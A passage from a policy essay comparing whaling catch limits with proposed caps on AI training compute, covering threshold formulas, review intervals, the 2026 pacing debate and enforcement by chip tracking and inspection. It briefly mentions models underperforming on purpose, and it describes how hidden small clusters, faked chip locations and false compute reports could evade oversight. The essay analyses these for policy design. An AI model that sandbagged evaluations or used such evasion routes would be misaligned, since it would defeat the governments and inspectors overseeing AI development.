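| 14 (60th percentile) | 7.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 5.1 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| 29 (80th percentile) | 3.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> |

After two years, the caps in the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 200. Sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could reach the lowest cap in nine days. A cautious version of this rule would soon forbid training runs that a university could afford, while an optimistic version might allow dangerous ones.

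Whale quota formulas can tolerate a poorly known growth rate because each new survey corrects the population estimate. A compute rule could likewise remeasure efficiency at each review instead of projecting it years ahead. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests adjusting the threshold whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best. If that level took 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP last year and takes 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> this year, regulators would divide the threshold by five. The paper proposes measuring performance with a broad set of tests, since tests for particular dangers miss the ones nobody has thought of, and adding a substantial safety margin.

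Basing the cap on measured trends is better than following a fixed schedule, but one unusual model could set the efficiency record and move the cap for everyone. A small model trained on a larger model's outputs could also look like a leap in efficiency. Aguirre's accounting rules therefore add the larger model's training compute to the small model's total, which the European Commission's guidelines do not require.

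Scher and colleagues would rather stop the efficiency gains. For monitored runs, developers could use only training methods from an approved list. If this worked perfectly, a would be 1 and the cap could stay where it was. But researchers could still discover better methods in secret, and a single discovery can greatly reduce the compute needed. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone reduced it by a factor of 7.2. A rule based on steady gains of three times a year would have immediately fallen almost two years behind.

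### A cap that depends on the distance from danger

Holding effective compute steady would at best freeze capability, wherever it happened to be when the rule began. A rule based on the distance from a stopping level, like the commercial whaling formula, could use the scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

new cap = old cap × 10<sup>(Z − S − M)/11</sup>

S is a cautious, high estimate of the score of the best model trained under the old cap. Z is the score at which new training stops, and M is the number of points that better methods will add before the next review. The 11 is roughly how many index points a tenfold increase in compute adds, assuming that fivefold yearly growth in compute accounts for about half of the index's recent rise of 15.5 points a year. If S reaches Z, the cap is zero.

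Suppose the old cap is 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and governments have set Z at 170, a number invented for this example. If methods keep improving at the recent rate, they add about 8 points in a year. The last column shows what happens if they improve twice as fast.

| Cautious estimate S | New cap if methods add 8 points | New cap if methods add 16 points |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
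| 165 | 5.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 170 or more | 0 | 0 |

Five index points represent about four months of progress. In the middle column, a difference of that size changes the rule from allowing developers 50% more compute to requiring a cut of almost half. Commercial whale quotas are also sensitive to the count, but the IWC's scientists reduced that sensitivity by giving each survey little weight. A compute rule could similarly average several tests, but it would then react more slowly to a real jump.

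Using a high percentile in this formula protects against chance variation in the scores, but not against tests that all miss the same ability. If every test reads five points too low, the cap would be almost three times too high. The formula also assumes that a point means the same thing everywhere on the scale, which nobody has established.

The stopping level, Z, is the weakest part, because nobody knows which score corresponds to a dangerous model. An error of 11 points in Z changes the cap by a factor of ten. The whaling formula's stopping level of 54% was also arbitrary, but biologists could simulate what happened to a population at that level. Governments could choose a low Z to be safe, but this would also stop useful models that pose little danger.

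A zero cap also leaves the chips in place. The AI Futures Project warns that companies would accumulate computing power during an international slowdown and could advance very fast if the agreement collapsed. A compute agreement would need to restrict how quickly developers could return to large training runs, like the limit on carrying forward unused whale strikes, but no one could rely on that restriction if the agreement had collapsed.

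### When no new test arrives

In the formula above, M grows with the time since the last evaluation, so the cap shrinks until someone completes a new evaluation. If methods add 8 points a year, the cap falls by a factor of about five each year, halving about every five months. This would give developers a strong reason to pay for evaluations and cooperate with the evaluators.

Opponents of AI development could exploit this by delaying the tests or cutting the evaluators' budget. Developers would be tempted instead to offer an easy test that kept the clock from running. The agreement would therefore have to specify in advance which tests count and who pays for them.

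Tests can also stop measuring capability because models have become too good for them, as happened with METR's time horizons above 16 hours. The cap would then fall because the measurement had failed. That would be hard to justify for bowheads, since ice that prevents a survey is not evidence about the whales. It is easier to justify for AI, because models outgrowing a test is a sign that their capability has risen. Still, regulators would need harder tests ready before the old ones stopped working, or they would end up stopping training only for lack of test questions.

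### Trying the rule on simulated AI progress

Researchers could test a compute rule on simulated developers, as the IWC's scientists tested theirs on simulated whales. They would give the rule only the test scores and see how far true capability rises past the stopping level. The harder trials might include:

- tests that read five points too low for ten years
- a discovery that cuts compute needs by a factor of seven overnight
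- models that do badly on purpose
- a company that trains a large model in secret
- an evaluation that arrives a year late.

A hand calculation illustrates what such trials might show. Suppose the rule is based on methods adding 8 points a year, but they start adding 16. With yearly reviews, the best new models could pass the stopping level by 8 points before anyone corrected the cap. Reviewing every three months would reduce the overshoot to 2 points, while the IWC's six-year interval would raise it to 48, or about three years of recent progress.

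The AI Futures Project has done something similar for its own proposals, using a model of AI progress and the central assumptions of two of its forecasters. It found that fixed limits on the share of compute used for research cause most of their delay at fairly low levels of capability. The project would prefer the delay to come later, when AI systems are more dangerous but also more useful for safety research. Allowing companies to use only older models for AI research slowed progress more at high levels of capability.

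Two sets of assumptions are far fewer than the IWC's scientists tried. The model itself is a bigger difficulty, because AI researchers disagree about whether faster research will speed up progress a little or enormously, while whale biologists disagreed about growth rates only within a narrow range. A rule could pass every trial and still fail if the simulations left out the case that came true. The trials would still be worth running because they could eliminate rules that fail even under mild assumptions.

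### How often to review the limit

At its maximum growth rate of 6.2% a year, a gray whale population doubles in about 11.5 years. The IWC's six-year limits therefore last about half a doubling time, in which the population can grow by at most 43%. Applying the same proportion to AI gives a rough idea of how often a compute limit would need review.

| What grows | Doubling time | Equivalent review interval |
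|---|---|---|
| Gray whales at their maximum rate | 11.5 years | 6 years |
| AI time horizons, historical pace | 210 days | 109 days |
| AI time horizons, 2025 pace | 135 days | 70 days |
| AI time horizons, twice the 2025 pace | 68 days | 35 days |
| Training efficiency, gain of 3 times a year | 230 days | 120 days |
| Training efficiency, gain of 10 times a year | 110 days | 57 days |

The comparison is only approximate, because doubling the time horizon does not necessarily double the danger. It also makes the whale system look safer than it is, since whale numbers can fall much faster than they can grow. Six-year limits work for gray whales largely because the hunt is so small. AI capabilities change fastest in the dangerous direction too, but AI has no equivalent of a small hunt to leave a margin for error.

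Most existing procedures are too slow for intervals like these. With a yearly conference, as in the 2023 treaty, time horizons would grow more than sixfold between meetings at the 2025 pace. In the EU, the Commission has to draft a new threshold, and the European Parliament and member governments then have three months to object, which alone is longer than 70 days. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, compared politics to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. He noted that AI models could hardly program at all four years earlier and now do most of the programming at the leading AI companies.

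Governments could meet this timetable only if most changes needed no vote. They could agree on the formula every few years and let a technical body apply it every two or three months. The IWC moved in this direction in 2018, when it made the renewal of subsistence limits nearly automatic. An AI procedure would have to keep changing the limit, however, whereas the whale procedure normally keeps it the same.

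Frequent changes to the cap would also cause problems. Epoch AI expects the longest training runs to reach about nine months. If methods add 8 points a year and the cap falls to match, it will fall by a factor of 3.5 during such a run. Developers will hurry to begin long runs before each review if the cap on the starting date applies, and they will have to plan for a limit they don't yet know if the cap on the final date applies.

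As a compromise, a run could continue under its original cap, but inspectors could stop it if interim tests showed a dangerous ability. Scher and colleagues already include this power for monitored runs. Checking the model before training ended would also reduce the need for a perfect formula.

### The 2026 dispute over pacing

How fast AI should advance became a public dispute in July 2026, when employees of leading AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. More than 1,300 employees eventually signed it, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Some state lawmakers have also called for an agreed pacing framework.

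The AI Futures Project's response to the letter proposes a specific limit, which the letter does not. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, with the results published. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable, and the government would adjust the shares as it measured progress. Publication is meant to discourage cheating, since a company that used its safety share to improve its models would also be helping its competitors.

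These are shares of a growing total, so a company that doubled its chips would also double the compute it could use to improve its models. This makes the proposal looser than a whale quota, which stays the same however many boats the hunters buy. It would be easier for companies to accept, because they could keep earning money from their existing models. The project's members agree that strict pacing should begin once AI can do all software engineering, which their central forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether strict pacing would help today.

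In November 2026, Amodei made a different proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

That wait is close to the 70-day interval in the table above, so it would give evaluators about one review period per model at the 2025 pace. It is much shorter than the nine-month minimum age that the AI Futures Project suggests for models used in AI research. In nine months, time horizons would double twice at the 2025 pace. Amodei's plan also sets no total that developers could use up, so it is closer to inspecting each whaling ship before it sails than to setting a quota.

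The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, responded to the letter in August 2026. It finds the term "pacing" vague and warns that slower progress could delay new medicines and economic growth. It proposes that the government identify the kinds of automated AI research that pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company passed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff to safety work or to spreading existing AI. Under this approach, AI might still improve much faster than it does now.

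The institute's evidence shows how much the limit would depend on the choice of measurement. In August 2026, Anthropic's own tests suggested that its Mythos models had started a faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration. A rule tied to Anthropic's results might have tightened the limit, while one tied to Epoch AI's would have left it unchanged. METR's assessment that autumn supported the faster trend, but only for Anthropic and with a wide range of uncertainty. The institute also wants at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, partly so that officials can measure such changes themselves.

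David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, rejected Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means an industry shaping the rules for its own benefit, usually to keep smaller competitors out. The suspicion is reasonable, since large companies can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than new ones. But the strength of the objection depends on the rule. A high cap on compute per training run would restrict the largest developers first. Tests and permits that every developer had to pay for would favour the largest companies, as would a quota based on each company's past compute use.

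A published formula would also leave less room for favouritism than case-by-case approval. The AI Futures Project prefers a system in which outside experts estimate each company's risk. It thinks this system could work best if run in good faith, but that a hostile government could use it to punish a company it disliked. A limit on compute applies to every leading company in the same way, and cheating is easier to prove.

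Another objection is that a limit in one country would let its rivals take the lead. Keep the Future Human accepts that developers can usually get around a local ban by moving elsewhere, and Aguirre's plan would let the United States lift its pause if other countries refused to join. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, partly because Chinese companies learn from American models. A national limit could therefore provide some time, but probably no more than a year. The government would also have to track the American lead to know when to loosen the limit, and the project's estimate of that lead ranges from four to eight months.

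## Reporting, sharing out and enforcing a limit

Alaska's bowhead hunters enforce their own strike limit, and the US government can take over if they fail. Commercial whaling relied much more on governments' honesty, and the Soviet Union left about a third of its catch unreported. In AI, inspectors could find large data centres fairly easily, but a low compute cap would also require them to find small ones.

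### From the IWC to the village

The United States and Russia share the bowhead limit. In 2008, NOAA described an arrangement that gave Russian hunters at most seven of that year's 82 strikes. For 2026, NOAA assigned 93 of the 100 strikes to the Alaska Eskimo Whaling Commission, which again leaves seven for Russian hunters. The two countries also have an arrangement for monitoring the shared quota, according to the Federal Register.

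The whaling commission consults its villages before dividing the strikes. In 1984 it had only 27 to divide. Barrow got eight, Point Hope got four, and Kivalina, Wales and Nuiqsut got one each. Under that year's rules, printed with NOAA's *Cooperative Agreement* (1984), villages were asked to transfer any strikes they didn't use.

During the hunt, captains report every day to their village's commissioner, who reports to the central office in Utqiaġvik. The office gives NOAA the number of strikes each month and a full report after each season, according to NOAA's *Final Environmental Impact Statement* (2018). Hunters record the date and place of every strike. If the whale escapes, they also have to explain what happened and estimate whether the wound could kill it. NOAA staff monitor the hunt too, under NOAA's *Cooperative Agreement* (2019). But the count of lost whales probably depends heavily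 on the crews' honesty, because a strike far out at sea is much easier to hide than a landed whale.

Whaling captains sign a registration form from the Alaska Eskimo Whaling Commission, promising to stop when their village has used its allocation. A captain who breaks the rules can lose the right to hunt for one to five seasons, pay a fine of up to $10,000, or both. The commission hears the case. If it can't agree with NOAA on the number of strikes or the size of a fine, an administrative law judge decides. NOAA can take over management if the commission doesn't do its job. NOAA normally has to let the hunters state their views in public first, but it can act at once if waiting might irreparably harm the whales.

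The 2019 agreement expired on 31 March 2026. NOAA's notice of 2 April still assigns the strikes through a cooperative agreement, so the two sides have presumably renewed it.

The commission has been lenient about honest mistakes. Hunters killed seven calves between 2008 and 2016, although the rules forbid it. NOAA gives the outcome for three cases, none of which led to a penalty. The hunters had mistaken the calves for small independent whales, and the deaths did not endanger the population. NOAA reports that the commission has imposed serious fines for other violations and stopped some hunters from whaling.

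### Why the hunters took over enforcement

Whaling captains founded the commission to fight the 1977 ban, but by March 1981 it had its own management plan and an agreement with NOAA. Its rules were meant to limit the hunt through the hunters' own customs and institutions. The agreement also protected registered captains from ordinary federal prosecution by making the commission's procedure the only way to punish them under the whaling laws. The hunters did not have to accept the IWC's authority over them. The 2019 version of the agreement states that it neither supports nor contradicts either side's position on that question.

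Cooperation brought the crews more whales. The limit rose from 18 strikes, the first limit set after the ban, to 67 a year as the counts improved. Crews also lost fewer of the whales they struck.

The hunters have not had to choose between obeying the limit and feeding their villages. Since 2003, every calculation with the Strike Limit Algorithm has shown that the 67 strikes they ask for are safe. It is hard to know how well the system would work if the algorithm allowed only 30.

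### The catches the Soviet Union hid

According to Ivashchenko and Clapham's *Too Much Is Never Enough*, Soviet whalers killed about 534,000 whales, and their government left about 179,000 of them unreported. The worst gap was for humpback whales in the Antarctic, where the Soviet Union killed 48,721 and reported 2,710.

Soviet crews had good reasons to ignore the limits. *Soviet Illegal Whaling* (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, 2011) describes a system in which workers earned a 25% bonus for meeting a production target and 60% for beating it by a fifth. Planners often raised the next year's target to match what the crews had just produced. Soviet inspectors sailed with the fleets but mostly helped the crews meet the targets.

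The Soviet Union opposed international observers for years. After observers boarded its ships in 1972, the large-scale illegal hunting stopped, although some fleets kept falsifying data for a few more years. The scale of the fraud became public only in 1993. Scientists could then correct much of the record because some Soviet biologists had secretly kept the real figures. One of them, Dmitriy Tormosov, had saved more than 57,000 records of individual whales.

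By then the false data had led the IWC to make at least one harmful decision. In the North Pacific, Soviet fleets killed large numbers of undersized female sperm whales and reported them as males. The IWC concluded that whalers were taking too many males, so it lowered the minimum length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to shift the hunt towards females, which were already badly depleted.

False catch reports also distort a formula like the Catch Limit Algorithm, which uses past catches to estimate the original population. Suppose a survey finds 10,000 whales and whalers have reported killing 5,000. If we ignore births and natural deaths, the original population seems to have been 15,000, so 67% of it remains. With the values used earlier (μ = 0.02 and γ = 3), the formula allows about 76 whales a year. If whalers actually killed 15,000, the original population was 25,000, only 40% remains, and the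 limit should be zero.

Later surveys would correct part of this error. If the population fell faster than the reported catches could explain, the algorithm would treat the whales as slow breeders and lower the limit. The IWC's trials allowed for records that left out half the catch, but the Soviet reports included only one in 18 of the humpbacks caught. Honest reports from other countries would reduce the error in the total, though perhaps not by enough.

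### Objecting and leaving

Governments can also escape an IWC limit openly. Norway objected to the commercial ban in time and killed at least 432 minke whales in 2017. Iceland did not object in time, but it left the IWC in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation stating that the ban would not apply to it. Wold notes in *Japan's Resumption of Commercial Whaling and Its Duty to Cooperate* that Iceland itself cast the deciding vote to approve the reservation.

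Japan withdrew its objection to the moratorium on commercial whaling and hunted under permits for scientific research instead. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that its Antarctic programme was not for research. Japan left the International Whaling Commission (IWC) on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling the next day, but only in its own waters, giving up the Antarctic hunt. Wold argues that the law of the sea still obliges Japan to work with the IWC and use its catch formula.

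Hurd's *Almost Saving Whales* describes a compromise proposed in 2010 that would have ended all objections and allowed some commercial whaling, with quotas below what whalers were taking. It failed partly because opponents of whaling refused to give up the zero limit, even in return for fewer whales being killed.

The right to object has kept some reluctant countries in the IWC, and Norway's hunt does not stop other countries from protecting the whales near their own coasts. Exceptions would do more harm to an AI agreement, because a single country outside it could build the dangerous model that the others had agreed not to build. The others would then have much less reason to keep to the limit.

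### What inspectors could find

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, governments enforcing a compute cap have to track new chips, find existing chips that someone has hidden, and make sure that nobody uses monitored chips for anything forbidden.

New chips are the easiest to track. TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits.

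Existing chips are harder to find. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but the data centres it has located hold only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the others, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

Satellites can spot large data centres by their cooling equipment. In one test, a program recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts, enough power for about 10,000 H100 chips, and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips uses the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

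The next table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach three of the proposed caps if each H100 ran at half its maximum speed. Lower-precision arithmetic could roughly halve these times.

| H100 chips | Chance of discovery | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Low | 23 days | 8 months | 64 years |
| 10,000 | Good, unless someone hides the site | 2 days | 23 days | 6 years |
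| 100,000 | High, though not certain | 6 hours | 2 days | 8 months |

Breaking a cap of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP within a year would require a cluster that is hard to hide, while breaking a cap of 10<sup>24</sup> would require only a site that looks like an ordinary building. So if governments keep lowering the cap as training methods improve, inspectors will have to look for smaller and smaller sites. Whaling limits don't have this problem, because a limit of 30 strikes is no harder to check than one of 67.

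The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single study based on open sources. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, and a government that tried hard might hide a larger one.

### What inspectors could prove

Inspectors who find a data centre still have to learn what its chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart would rather follow chips than buildings, because developers are learning to train one model across many sites, each with perhaps 5,000 chips. They examine several methods:

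- Inspectors could count the chips and install cameras. Governments could start this now, and it would show that the chips had not left the building, but not what they were calculating.
- Future chips could prove roughly where they are by how quickly they exchange signals with servers in known places. Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.
- A data centre could keep a log of its work, and inspectors could rerun some of it to check that the log is true. They would need computers that both sides trust not to leak secrets.
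- Technicians could connect chips in groups of, say, 128, with only slow links between groups. The chips could still answer users' questions but would be very inefficient for a large training run.

Logs help only if they leave few hours unexplained. In 30 days, 10,000 chips run for a total of 7.2 million hours. If inspectors can account for 90% of that time, the remaining 720,000 hours are enough for about 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP at the speed assumed above. That rules out a secret run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP within the month, but not one of 10<sup>24</sup>. If the same share stayed unexplained for eight months, the hours would add up to enough for a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

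Most of the technical methods need years of development. Scher and Thiergart think physical access could often replace them, if governments allowed it. They also expect interviews and protection for whistleblowers to work well. The Soviet case suggests that whistleblowers need legal protection, since the biologists who knew the real catches could not legally reveal them.

False reports of training compute would also distort a cap that falls as training becomes more efficient. If a company used 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train a model and reported half of that, its methods would look twice as efficient as they were. A rule that lowers the cap in proportion would then halve it for everyone, including competitors that reported honestly.

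### Who has a reason to cheat

The bowhead hunters have unusually good reasons to keep to their limit. They want to hunt the same whales in 30 years. They can't sell the meat, so a village gains little by taking more than it can eat or share. If one village cheats, the other ten risk losing their right to manage the hunt.

AI companies are more like the Soviet crews, whose pay depended on producing more each year. A company that secretly trains a better model may win customers from its rivals, and a government that does so may gain a military advantage. If the model proves dangerous, other people bear much of the harm. A $10,000 fine would be trivial for a large AI company. A ban on training for a year or more, like the hunters' loss of a season, would be a much more serious threat.

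Companies and governments share an interest in avoiding a disaster, and each would find a limit easier to accept if it could see that its rivals were obeying. That would require inspections that outsiders trust. The whaling commission can judge its own members partly because wrongly excusing a mistake leads to the loss of at most a few whales, whereas a committee of AI companies could do far more damage by excusing a forbidden training run.

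### Dividing an AI allowance

A cap on each training run can be the same for everyone, but a compute quota has to be divided among developers. For the bowhead hunt, the IWC accepted a method in 1986 that calculates the communities' need from the size of their Native population and the number of whales they landed in the past. That need is limited by how much whale people can eat, whereas AI developers' demand for compute has no similar limit, because each could use more to get ahead of the others.

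Each way of dividing a quota would favour someone different:

- **Past use** would favour the largest companies and reward anyone who rushed to train more before the quota began.
- **Equal shares per company** would help small developers, but large ones could split into several companies to collect more shares.
- **Population** would favour countries such as India, which could sell what their own developers did not need.
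- **An auction** would favour the richest companies and raise money for governments, which could spend it on inspections.

The United States and China would probably find it harder to agree on how to divide a compute quota than the United States and Russia did with bowhead whales. Russian hunters wanted to strike only a few whales, and the limit was high enough for both sides. A compute quota low enough to slow AI development would give both countries less than they wanted.

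Transfers would need stricter rules too. Which village uses a strike makes little difference to the bowhead population. But if ten companies each had an allowance of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and nine sold theirs to the tenth, it could train one model with 10<sup>27</sup>. The total would stay the same, but the model would probably be much more capable than any the ten could have trained separately. A tradable quota therefore also needs a cap on each training run.
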